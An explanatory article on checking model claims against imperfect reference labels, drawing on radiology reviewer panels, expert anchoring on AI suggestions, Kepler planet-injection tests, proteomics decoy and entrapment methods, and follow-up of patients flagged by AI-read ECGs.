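6. Decide in advance how to settle disagreements and how to count the "cannot tell" answers. People who make these choices afterwards may favor the result they hoped for, even without meaning to.
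7. Report how often the reviewers disagreed. A final label looks equally certain whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1.

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes what can happen without an agreed definition. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) and macular edema (swelling at the center of the retina). The protocol treated fatty deposits as a sign of edema if they lay within one "disc diameter" of the center, but some specialists used two. Their discussions revealed the mismatch, and the researchers had to leave the independent edema grades out of their analysis.

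A Kenyan study of children's chest X-rays, *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, is a good model for choosing the films. Its arbitration panel received every film on which two readers disagreed and a random 13% of those on which they agreed. A hospital needs a fair number of these controls, because small samples give imprecise rates. If reviewers see an enlarged heart on 10 of 100 controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. Some of those 10 hearts may really be enlarged, because reports omit so many enlarged hearts, so the best controls are films of patients with a normal heart confirmed by ultrasound.

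Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, followed most of the protocol but set no rule for resolving disagreements. They asked a radiologist and two trainees to regrade 50 knee X-rays from a public dataset for arthritis, on a scale from 0 to 4. The readers didn't see the dataset's labels, an AI's predictions or one another's grades. They then discussed the films they disagreed on, and some films with the same set of votes received different final grades. The panel gave 23 of the 50 films a final grade of 1, which the researchers treated as undecided.

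Most of an AI assistant's apparent benefit came from those 23 undecided films. Fifty-one high-school students had labelled the same X-rays with and without its help. When the researchers scored the students against the dataset's labels, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the assistant. On the 27 films that the panel could decide, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant. On the undecided films, the assistant moved students towards the dataset's label.

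The students sometimes followed the assistant when it was wrong. Most of these mistakes were false alarms if undecided films counted as healthy, but all were missed arthritis if those films counted as arthritic. A researcher who chose the rule after seeing the data could have reported either result. The panel is also not clearly better than the labels it was checking. Before discussion, its members' agreement on the five-grade scale was only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

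### Votes, discussion and senior adjudicators

*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of resolving disagreements. Six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays, in two panels of three that had no contact with each other. A reliable method should usually lead both panels to the same answer. The table shows their agreement as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

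| Finding | Two individual radiologists | Panels: majority vote | Panels: positive if any reader says so | Panels: discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
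| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The best method depends on why the radiologists disagree. They disagreed about fractures because some had overlooked a subtle one. Once a colleague pointed it out, the others generally accepted it, so counting a fracture as present if any reader saw one worked as well as discussion and took less time. They disagreed about edema because they used different thresholds for diagnosing it, and discussion helped most there. For cloudy areas, they often disagreed about what the cloudiness represented, and a majority vote worked as well as discussion.

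The radiologists held these discussions through anonymous written comments, so nobody could defer to a senior colleague. In one case, a reader who had been outvoted over an enlarged heart measured it against the width of the chest and convinced the other two. But in another, both panels discussed the same possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions. For nodules, discussion slightly reduced agreement. One panel had more often chosen a "hedge" answer, which the researchers counted as "present".

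Alpha measures whether a second panel would give the same answer, so it can be high even when both panels make the same mistake. Still, the rise in agreement on fractures and edema suggests that discussion did more than spread one reader's opinion, since comments in one panel couldn't influence the other.

In Krause and colleagues' study, a majority vote of three retina specialists found only 88.1% of the moderate or worse retinopathy that the same specialists recognized after discussion. Because the standard was their own final consensus, this figure shows how much discussion changed their minds, not how accurate they were. They discussed only the photographs on which they had disagreed, so any errors all three shared would have remained.

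Discussion also affected how good the model looked. An early sign of retinopathy is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, which may fill one pixel or less of a low-resolution photograph. When the researchers gave their model sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease barely improved with majority-vote labels but rose from 0.952 to 0.984 with the labels from discussion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Missed microaneurysms were also the most common reason that a separate panel of ophthalmologists, voting by majority, differed from the specialists' consensus. So the majority-vote labels had probably hidden a real improvement in the model's ability to detect disease.

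A single senior adjudicator is cheaper than a panel, but Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that the adjudicator's label is just one more expert opinion, which a different adjudicator might reverse. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call a particular heart enlarged. Two adjudicators chosen at random would contradict each other 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and two panels of three radiologists, each deciding by independent majority vote, would still do so 46% of the time. If 90% of radiologists would call the heart enlarged, using panels helps much more, reducing disagreement from 18% to 5%. A vote is therefore good at correcting occasional slips but does little for borderline cases.

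Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases with high and low expert agreement. They compared Google's Gemini 3 with three radiologists on CheXpert films, using the majority view of five other radiologists as the standard. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists scored 0.68 and the model 0.66 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed findings and false alarms. But on the films where all five agreed, the radiologists led by 0.35. The overall scores were close because they included films on which even experts score poorly. Films on which experts disagree are still worth keeping when looking for findings the annotators missed, because a model that sees more than its annotators is likely to do so on difficult films.

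### Disputed passages from medical chatbots

For factual claims in text, reviewers can also check published evidence. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) compared this approach with expert judgment, using chatbots' answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. To ensure there were errors to find, they had told one chatbot to insert an error into each of its answers, which made up 140 of the 541. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for errors in each answer, and then GPT-5 did the same.

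The researchers sent 834 passages for further review. The first annotators had disagreed about 402 of them, and GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389. In 35 more, no one had found the error that the chatbot was supposed to have inserted. The last 8 contained errors that annotators had found and GPT-5 had missed. General practitioners judged every passage from their own knowledge, and fact-checkers did so after searching for a reliable source.

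| | Passages | Wrong according to medical experts | Wrong according to fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-5 | 592 | 530 (90%) | 514 (87%) |
| Not flagged by GPT-5 | 242 | 173 (71%) | 115 (48%) |

The 592 flagged passages include the 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged. Cecil and Freedman don't report how many of those 389 the medical experts upheld, but we can work out a minimum from the table. The experts rejected only 62 of GPT-5's flags in total, so they upheld at least 327 of the 389 (84%).

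It is less clear how much the experts' verdicts are worth. Two medical experts judged 114 of the passages. Both found an error in 90, neither did in 2, and they disagreed about 22, so they agreed 81% of the time. But they found errors so often that two people marking passages at random at the same rate would have agreed about 80% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

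alpha = 1 − (observed / expected) = 1 − (0.193 / 0.203) = 0.05.

The same calculation gives an alpha of about 0.15 for the fact-checkers, who agreed on 67% of passages. A low alpha doesn't prove that the reviewers were guessing. Even good reviewers can get one when almost every passage in a sample contains an error, because they have few correct passages on which to show that they can tell the difference.

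GPT-5's score depended almost entirely on which labels the researchers used. When they counted only the passages on which all the first annotators agreed, six contained an error, and the *precision* of GPT-5's flags (the share that are correct) was 2%. When they added the medical experts' verdicts, the precision of the same flags was 90%, and the fact-checkers' verdicts also gave 90%. These higher figures favor GPT-5 somewhat, because reviewers had examined the flags being scored. New runs of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini had a precision of 81% to 83%, but some of their new flags counted as wrong only because nobody had reviewed them.

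### Did the review favor the flags?

Cecil and Freedman's instructions encouraged the medical experts to find errors by stating, "Some reviewers noticed issues with this excerpt". Each expert gave a first verdict and then read comments from the annotators or GPT-5, without knowing who had written them. Only experts who had found no error, or had said they needed to do more research, then judged the passage again, "assuming the comments are correct". Although experts could go back and change earlier answers, this extra question could only increase the number of errors found, much as discrepant analysis can only raise a test's score.

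In 65% of their first verdicts, the experts said the passage contained an error, and they said the same in a further 20% after reading the comments. The 65% is the safer figure, although the experts already knew when they gave their first verdicts that someone had objected to the passage. In 12% of verdicts, they first said they needed to do more research, and they changed almost all of these to errors after reading the comments.

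Some comments were clearly useful. One chatbot had listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools, and an expert at first saw nothing wrong. GPT-5 commented that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and typically doesn't cause greasy stools. The expert replied, "I was initially wrong", and explained that the body absorbs fat higher up in the gut.

In other cases the reviewers agreed on the label but not on the reason. GPT-5 flagged a chatbot's passage as wrong, partly for exaggerating the calorie needs of people with cystic fibrosis. A fact-checker found hospital guidance that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than others. The medical expert thought many children with it need two or three times the usual amount, but still marked the passage as wrong.

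Failing to find a claim on a few web pages is weak evidence that it is false. When a chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue, a fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no support and judged the claim fabricated. A medical expert judged it correct because some patients do have this complication.

Some of the apparent errors also came from a change in what counted as an error. The first annotators didn't have to check references, but the experts' instructions gave references to non-existent publications as an example of a minor error. Of the passages that the experts judged wrong, 21% had a comment about citations.

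The review's most serious weakness is that it included no ordinary, undisputed passages, so nobody knows how often these experts would have found an error in one. Their 71% rate for passages that GPT-5 hadn't flagged doesn't help, because other people had objected to most of those. Suppose the experts upheld every correct flag. By the formula for correcting graders' errors, their 90% approval rate would mean that about 89% of the flags were correct if they would also have upheld 10% of incorrect flags, but only half were correct if they would have upheld 80%.

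Experts changed far fewer labels in *CARF* (Agarwal, Visokay and colleagues, 2026), where a model decided which papers belonged in a literature review. When the model disagreed with labels that people had already rechecked once, an expert reviewed its reasoning and changed the label in 114 of 1,346 cases (8%). The expert's main task was to write corrections to the model's reasoning, which may have encouraged the opposite bias from Cecil and Freedman's instructions. The models and tasks also differed, so we can't attribute the gap between 8% and 90% to the instructions alone. Control items in both studies would have shown how much the instructions mattered.

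### How strongly a suggestion sways an expert

In *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (2020), Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues measured anchoring by planting errors in suggested labels. Ten pathology experts marked dividing cells in images of tumors, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, by correcting marks they believed a computer had made. The researchers had secretly removed the marks from 149 dividing cells and marked 149 cells that weren't dividing.

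Without help, the experts had marked 14% to 26% of those 149 non-dividing cells as dividing, depending on how convincing the cells looked. When the marks were already there, the experts left 71% to 84% of the marks in place. They were also less likely to notice a real dividing cell if the computer had left it unmarked. For the most obvious of these cells, the share they found fell from 66% to 41%.

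This was partly because an expert had to delete a false mark but could accept it by doing nothing. The suggestions helped overall because most were right. The experts' agreement with the reference labels rose from 0.43 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the time per image fell from 338 seconds to 111. So showing experts the suggestions may be a good way to label a large dataset quickly, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model's disputed claims are true. Anchoring was much weaker when the experts sorted easily distinguished cells from horses with asthma. They corrected 78% of the false labels, and they labeled 86% of the same cells correctly when working unaided.

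Radiologists can be swayed just as easily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

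Other recent studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7% of assessments. But the AI's figure influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Its influence grew when they were short of time, though their own estimates still counted slightly more. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found instead that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight. It also found that they treat these predictions as independent of what they already know, so they may count the same evidence twice.

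An expert who gives the same wrong answer as a model might have been wrong without it too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 93 of these, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's error, but the pathologists had changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one in only 12. In the other 81, they had also been wrong without the model. Without the unaided readings, all 93 might have looked like cases of anchoring on the model's answer.

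Reviewers need to form their own opinion before they see a disputed claim, because hiding the claim's source is not enough to prevent anchoring. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. Hiding the source can even make reviewers less critical. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), radiologists giving second opinions on mammograms corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether that reader was an AI or a person, but only 13.6% when they didn't.

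Reviewers who have all seen the same claim are also not independent of one another. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, agreement among radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they could see the AI's output. That increase would make a panel look more reliable even on X-rays where the AI was wrong.

But blinded reviewers will miss real findings because they don't know where to look. Duggan and colleagues' radiologists overlooked fractures that they accepted as soon as a colleague pointed them out, and the unaided experts in Marzahl and colleagues' study found only 26% to 66% of the real dividing cells that the researchers later left unmarked. A two-stage review can avoid much of this trade-off. Reviewers judge each film or passage first without seeing the claim, then again after seeing it, and the researchers report both answers.

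In the second stage, some control items should include a false claim that looks as plausible as the model's. If reviewers accept 85% of the model's claims and 10% of the false ones, most of the model's claims are probably real. If they accept 70% of the false ones, their approval of the model's claims is much weaker evidence that those claims are real.

### When experts cannot see the feature

Even with a good protocol, experts can't settle some disputes by re-examining the same image. Krause and colleagues used fatty deposits as a stand-in for macular edema because diagnosing the swelling generally requires stereoscopic images or an OCT scan, which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. If a model reported edema from a flat photograph without visible deposits, three specialists could all see no sign of it and still be wrong to reject the claim.

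*Automated detection of radiolucent foreign body aspiration on chest CT* concerns inhaled objects that can be hard to see on a scan because X-rays pass through them. Three experienced radiologists read the scans without seeing the results of bronchoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the airways with a camera. If the model flagged an object that all three had missed, the bronchoscopy could show whether it was there, while a fourth reading of the same scan would add little.

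Sossavi and colleagues had independent evidence of this kind for their mammograms. Two radiologists reviewed the areas that the AI had marked as suspicious and saw nothing abnormal in 23 of them. Tissue samples or two years of normal follow-up showed that all 23 were false alarms. Without that evidence, the right answer would have been "cannot tell from this image", because calling them false alarms would assume that a radiologist can see every cancer that a mammogram contains.

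## Can planted truths and planted fakes measure how often a model invents?

When nobody can tell whether a model's claims are true, researchers can still measure its error rates on cases they made themselves. They can add realistic objects, called *planted truths*, to the data and count how many the model misses. They can also give it *planted fakes*, which are data that cannot contain such an object, so anything it reports there is an invention.

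Control items test human reviewers in much the same way, and AI developers plant bugs in code to train models that review it. Astronomers and protein chemists have developed the idea furthest, because their software reports thousands of findings that nobody can check one by one. The method needs only the software's inputs and outputs, so it works whether the software is a neural network or a list of fixed tests.

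### Planting planets in Kepler's data

NASA's Kepler telescope recorded the brightness of about 200,000 stars between 2009 and 2013. When a planet passes in front of its star (a *transit*), the star dims slightly, and the dip repeats once per orbit. Software searched the records for repeating dips and found 32,534 signals, most of them caused by the telescope or by changes in the stars. A second program, the Robovetter, tested each signal and passed 4,034 as planet candidates. *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting catalogue, the mission's first to include an estimate of how many candidates were noise.

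Most of the stars are too dim, and the planets too small, for astronomers to confirm the candidates by other methods. The researchers therefore altered Kepler's data in three ways and ran the software again:

- **Injection:** They added a simulated transit signal to the images of each of 146,294 stars.
- **Inversion:** They turned each star's brightness record upside down. Real dips became bumps, which the search ignores, so anything it found was a false alarm.
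- **Scrambling:** They kept each year of data intact but changed the order of the years, so that a planet's transits no longer came at regular intervals.

Inverted and scrambled records each keep most, but not all, of the original noise. *Planet Detection Metrics* (Coughlin, 2017) explains that many false signals are roughly wave-shaped and look similar upside down, so inversion preserves them. But a pixel hit by a cosmic ray can suddenly lose sensitivity, and inversion turns that drop into a rise. Scrambling preserves these drops but reproduces fewer of the false signals that recur every 372 days, the time Kepler takes to orbit the Sun.

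The injected planets measure *completeness*, the share of real planets that end up in the catalogue, called sensitivity in medicine. The first search found 45,377 of them, or 31%. That figure is low partly because the researchers deliberately injected many planets too small to detect. The Robovetter then passed 85.2% of those the search found. According to *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020), most of the losses came from tests meant to catch signals that don't look like transits, which rejected about 12% of the injected planets.

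### How many of the candidates were noise?

*Reliability* is the share of candidates that are real. Thompson and colleagues counted only candidates caused by noise as false, so a pair of eclipsing stars mistaken for a planet would not lower it.

They began with the Robovetter's *effectiveness*, *E*, the share of fakes that it rejects. It passed 119 of 28,735 fakes, so *E* was 99.59%. This doesn't mean that only 0.41% of the candidates are noise, because the 0.41% is a share of all false alarms, and Kepler's data contain many more false alarms than planets. The Robovetter rejected 28,500 of the real signals. If those are 99.59% of the false alarms, the number that slipped through is 28,500 × (1 − *E*)/*E*, or about 119. (This matches the number of fakes that passed only because the two datasets are about the same size.) Dividing by the number of candidates gives the paper's formula for reliability:

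*R* = 1 − (*N*<sub>rejected</sub> / *N*<sub>candidates</sub>) × (1 − *E*)/*E* = 1 − (28,500 / 4,034) × (0.0041 / 0.9959) = 97%.

The result is very different for small planets with orbits of about a year, which Kepler was built to find. They produce only a few shallow dips. Mullally, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection*, did the same calculation for weak signals that repeat every 200 to 500 days:

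| | All signals | Weak signals, 200–500 days |
|---|---|---|
| Signals found | 32,534 | 3,341 |
| Rejected | 28,500 | 3,274 |
| Passed as candidates | 4,034 | 67 |
| Share of fakes rejected | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Expected false alarms among candidates | 119 | 56 |
| Reliability | 97% | 16% |

The Robovetter rejects fakes nearly as well in the second column, but real planets are so few that the remaining false alarms outnumber them. Extra claims about enlarged hearts have the same problem.

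When real objects are this rare, a tiny change in effectiveness makes a large difference to reliability. Thompson and colleagues put effectiveness for these weak signals at 98.8% instead of 98.3%, and reliability at about 37% instead of 16%. They got a reliability of 24% using only the inverted data and 51% using only the scrambled data, and they think the truth probably lies in between.

Astronomers can make the list more reliable by accepting fewer candidates. The researchers reran the Robovetter 10,000 times with small random changes to its measurements, and scored each signal by how often it passed. Keeping only weak, long-period signals that scored above 0.6 raised reliability to 85%, while completeness stayed above 50%. They also estimated the true number of detectable planets by multiplying the number of candidates by reliability and dividing by completeness. This estimate barely changed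 when they moved the cutoff, which is some evidence that the two rates are consistent with each other.

### Decoys in protein chemistry

To identify the proteins in a sample, chemists cut them into short chains of amino acids called *peptides*. A mass spectrometer breaks up the peptides and records the masses of the fragments as a *spectrum*. Software then compares each spectrum with those expected from a database of known peptides and picks the best match. It nearly always finds one, even when the spectrum is noise or the database lacks the true peptide.

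*Target-decoy search* estimates how many of these matches are wrong. For each real peptide (a *target*) in the database, chemists add a false one (a *decoy*), usually made by reversing or shuffling the target's amino acids. *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics* credits the idea to Moore and colleagues. Elias and Gygi described it in detail in 2007.

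Suppose that 1,000 target matches and 10 decoy matches score above some threshold. The decoy matches are all wrong, and if a wrong match is equally likely to land on a target or a decoy, about 10 of the target matches are wrong too. The chemist discards the decoys and estimates that 10 of the remaining 1,000 matches, or 1%, are wrong. This expected share of accepted claims that are false is called the *false discovery rate*. Elias and Gygi originally calculated it with the decoys included, which gives about 20 wrong matches out of 1,010, or 2%.

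Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, describe a slightly stricter rule with a mathematical guarantee. It adds one to the number of decoys before dividing, which gives 11/1,000, or 1.1%. A chemist who wanted a 1% limit would have to raise the threshold a little. The guarantee covers the average over many experiments, so the actual share of errors in a single list can be higher or lower.

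The Kepler researchers ran the fakes through the software separately, so they needed the number of rejected signals to work out how many false alarms it had accepted. Decoys compete with real peptides for the same spectra, so counting the decoy matches is enough.

### Testing the decoys with more fakes

The estimate is too low if the software can distinguish decoys from targets. Many programs use machine learning to re-rank the matches, with decoys as examples of wrong answers. Wen and colleagues point out that this can leak information about which sequences are decoys when several spectra come from the same peptide. The program may then rank decoys lower without also lowering wrong target matches. In the example, there might be 30 wrong targets for the 10 decoys, and the true rate would be 3%.

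An *entrapment* test can reveal this. Researchers add a second set of false sequences, such as plant peptides in a search of human cells, but don't tell the software that they are false. Suppose they add as many as there are original targets, and the program reports 1,000 peptides at a claimed false discovery rate of 1%. If 8 of the 1,000 are entrapment sequences, at least 0.8% of the list is wrong. A similar number of the original targets are probably wrong as well, which brings the estimate to 1.6%. The general formula is

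*N*<sub>E</sub>(1 + 1/*r*) / (*N*<sub>T</sub> + *N*<sub>E</sub>),

where *N*<sub>E</sub> and *N*<sub>T</sub> are the numbers of entrapment sequences and original targets reported, and *r* is the ratio of entrapment sequences to original targets in the database. Wen and colleagues prove that, if wrong matches land on either group in proportion to its size, this estimate is on average too high, so it serves as an upper bound. Here the claimed 1% lies between the two bounds, and the test is inconclusive. With 4 entrapment sequences the upper bound would be 0.8%, and the program would pass. With 15 the lower bound would be 1.5%, and it would fail.

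Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 entrapment studies and found that only three had used a valid method to show that a program kept to its limit. Several of the others had treated the lower bound as proof of success.

Wen and colleagues then tested the programs. Four established ones, which analyze spectra from one selected peptide at a time, appeared to keep their error rates within the claimed limits. Three others, for a method that fragments many peptides at once, did not do so consistently. The worst results came from single cells, which contain very little protein. At a claimed error rate of 1%, the actual rate was between 2.3% and 4.7% for the program DIA-NN and between 3.8% and 7.6% for Spectronaut. DIA-NN's list for those data was about 48% longer than it would have been at a true 1%. A program that underestimates its errors can therefore seem to discover more than one that estimates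 them accurately.

The entrapment sequences in these tests were shuffled, and Madej and Lam have called this circular because decoys are often shuffled too. Neither kind can reproduce errors in which the software confuses two real peptides with similar spectra. Wen and colleagues accept part of the objection but reply that the lower bound holds as long as the entrapment sequences are absent from the sample. The evidence that some programs failed is therefore stronger than the evidence that others passed. Entrapment sequences from another species have a different problem, because the sample may be contaminated with that species.

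The 2026 paper *ProjDIA* introduces a new search program and reports the observed share of entrapment sequences separately from the corrected estimate. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, also from 2026, argues that ordinary entrapment has problems when software searches in several stages, and proposes a new design.

### Peptides that no database contains

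A database search cannot find a peptide missing from its database. *De novo* models such as InstaNovo, a neural network, instead predict the sequence directly from the spectrum. They are useful for little-studied species and new variants of known proteins, but when they predict a sequence that no database contains, there is no label to check it against.

Decoys don't help here, because there is no list of candidates to add them to. The model can write any sequence, so we have no reason to expect its mistakes to match a prepared set of fakes.

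The group behind InstaNovo at first estimated errors from the spectra that a database search had also identified. They found the confidence cutoff that gave an acceptable error rate on those spectra, then applied it to the rest. *Accurate de novo sequencing of the modified proteome with OmniNovo* (2025) uses a similar method with a 1% limit. But a database search tends to identify the clearest spectra, from well-known peptides. Mabona, Eloff and colleagues (2025), in *De novo peptide sequencing rescoring and FDR estimation with Winnow*, warn that such a cutoff is often too optimistic for the remaining spectra.

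Their alternative, Winnow, estimates the probability that each sequence is correct. It combines InstaNovo's confidence with other evidence, such as how many of the expected fragments appear in the spectrum and how much higher the model scored its first answer than its second. A small neural network trained on database matches weighs this evidence. The false discovery rate is the average probability of error among the accepted sequences. If 1,000 accepted sequences have an average 95% probability of being correct, about 50 should be wrong, a rate of 5%.

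On spectra from HeLa cells, a widely used line of human cells, Winnow's actual error rate came close to the 5% target, while the old method exceeded it. A general version trained on eight datasets also gave accurate probabilities on data from a roundworm it hadn't seen in training, but its error estimates were too high for peptides that cells display to the immune system. Most laboratories cut proteins with the enzyme trypsin, and peptides cut in other ways made up less than 1% of the training data.

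It is unclear how much these results show about new peptides. For spectra without a database match, Mabona and colleagues counted a sequence as correct if it occurs anywhere in the known human proteins. This test counts a correctly identified new peptide as an error, and it accepts a wrong sequence that happens to occur in a known human protein. It is reasonable for HeLa cells, whose proteins are well known, but weakest for the little-studied samples where de novo models are most useful. Winnow also learned its probabilities from labelled spectra, so they could be wrong for peptides unlike the labelled ones.

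A laboratory could instead plant truths by making peptides that are in no database, then count how often the model misreads their spectra. But pure synthetic peptides would probably give cleaner spectra than a mixture from living cells, so the measured error rate might be too low.

### When planted cases are unlike natural ones

All of these methods depend on planted cases resembling natural ones. Fakes that are too easy make a model look more reliable than it is. When Thompson and colleagues inverted Kepler's data, the search also flagged the edges of large upside-down transits and eclipses. These signals have no counterpart in the real data and the Robovetter rejects them easily, so the researchers removed all fakes that came from stars with known candidates or eclipses.

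The choice of fakes affects the reliability estimate. By a rough calculation, 37% reliability means that about 42 of the 67 weak, long-period candidates are false alarms. If the researchers had doubled the number of fakes by adding ones that the Robovetter always rejects, the share that passed would have halved. The formula would then have given about 21 false alarms and a reliability of 69% for the same candidates.

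Some apparent fakes also come from real signals. A few stars briefly brighten, for example when a companion's gravity focuses their light, and this looks like a transit when the light curve is turned upside down. The researchers removed these signals too, because passing one is little evidence of how the Robovetter handles noise.

To test whether the remaining fakes were realistic, the researchers compared why the Robovetter rejected fakes and real signals. The reasons were broadly similar, but for signals with certain periods, the shares rejected for each reason differed by as much as 40%. They could not turn this difference into a margin of error for reliability.

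Fakes can also become too easy because developers tune their software on them. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) notes that the Kepler team used the inverted and scrambled data to set the Robovetter's thresholds. The team then measured the Robovetter's reliability on the same data, which could make it look somewhat more reliable than it is. The team later scrambled the data in two other orders, and those runs could provide a fairer test.

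Planted truths can fail by being too typical. The injected planets each orbited one star and transited at regular intervals, but a planet that orbits two stars transits at irregular times. The final catalogue contains none of the confirmed planets of this kind, and the 85.2% pass rate doesn't reflect their loss. The Robovetter also rejected Kepler-283c, a confirmed planet whose slightly irregular transits blurred into the wrong shape when the software overlaid them. Likewise, a developer who added textbook tumors to medical scans would learn how often a model finds textbook tumors. Annotators seldom miss those, so the developer would learn little about the unusual tumors that a model might find and annotators might miss.

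### From an error rate to a single claim

Even with realistic fakes, these methods give an error rate for a group of claims but don't identify which claims are wrong. *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps* makes this point about decoys, which can show that about 10 of 1,000 matches are wrong but not which 10.

There is also no single correct group to compare each claim with. In 2015, astronomers announced with 99.76% confidence that Kepler-452b was a real planet, in a roughly year-long orbit around a star like the Sun. They had ruled out eclipsing stars but had not allowed for the chance that the signal was noise. Mullally and colleagues found that 16% of weak, long-period candidates were real. The share was about 50% for those around stars broadly like the Sun, and 92% for the nine of these that scored at least as high as Kepler-452b.

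The smallest group resembles Kepler-452b most closely, but its figure is the least certain, because one more fake passing the Robovetter would have changed it by 8 percentage points. *Re-Evaluating Small Long-Period Confirmed Planets From Kepler* (2019) put the odds of a false alarm versus a planet at 0.86 to 1, or about a 54% chance that the planet is real. All these figures are below the 99% that astronomers usually require.

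Looking more closely at the same data doesn't help much either. Mullally and colleagues printed the four dips attributed to Kepler-452b next to four from an inverted record, all unlabelled, and wrote that it was not clear by eye which set belonged to the claimed planet.

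## What became of patients whom medical AI flagged against the record?

Looking again at the same X-ray or light curve often can't settle whether a model's extra claim is true. In medicine, researchers can also wait to see what happens to the patient. If a model flags a heart or breast that doctors considered normal, and the patient later develops the disease, the diagnosis is *independent evidence*, which neither the model nor the annotators used. But it may not show that the patient already had the disease when the model flagged it.

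### Weak hearts and normal scans

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. It is cheap and quick, but it doesn't directly show how well the heart pumps. Doctors assess pumping with an ultrasound scan that measures the *ejection fraction*, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. They usually regard 50% or more as normal.

In 2019, Attia and colleagues trained a neural network to detect an ejection fraction below 35% from an ECG alone, using tracings from 35,970 patients who had also had a scan. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (Kim, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with a normal scan but a positive result from the model had a fourfold higher risk of later developing a weak heart, and a 10% risk of having one within five years.

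Kim and colleagues suggest that some of these apparent false positives were early disease that ultrasound couldn't yet show. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls such people "previvors", meaning that they have a hidden but elevated risk. But a 10% risk means that about 90 of every 100 flagged people would not have a weak heart five years later. If the fourfold increase applies to the five-year risk, two or three of the other ten would have developed one even at the rate for unflagged people. The remaining seven or eight cases could reflect early detection or something else.

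Other false positives resulted from the researchers' choice of cutoff. Among people whose flags counted as false because their ejection fraction was 35% or higher, 59% were between 35% and 49%. In a later test of the model, about 40% were in that range. People in that range already had weaker hearts than normal, so the model hadn't predicted anything about their future.

Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes*, followed 1,007 London patients for two years after a routine heart scan. A model derived from the Mayo Clinic's work analysed a 15-second recording from an ECG-equipped stethoscope. It flagged 339 patients as having an ejection fraction of 40% or less, and the scan confirmed this in 84. Of the 255 apparent false positives, 49 had an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%, and 206 had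 a normal one.

The cleanest comparison is between those 206 patients and the 626 who also had a normal scan but whom the model didn't flag:

| Within two years | Flagged (206) | Not flagged (626) |
|---|---|---|
| Died from any cause | 42 (20%) | 60 (10%) |
| Went into hospital with heart failure | 13 (6%) | 6 (1%) |
| Had any major event (death, heart attack, stroke or mini-stroke, or hospital admission for heart failure) | 56 (27%) | 75 (12%) |

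The flagged patients clearly did worse, but the study didn't track whether their hearts later weakened. Most of the difference came from deaths, which could have had any cause. Hospital admission for heart failure is closer to the model's prediction, but only 19 patients were admitted for it, and heart failure can occur with a normal ejection fraction.

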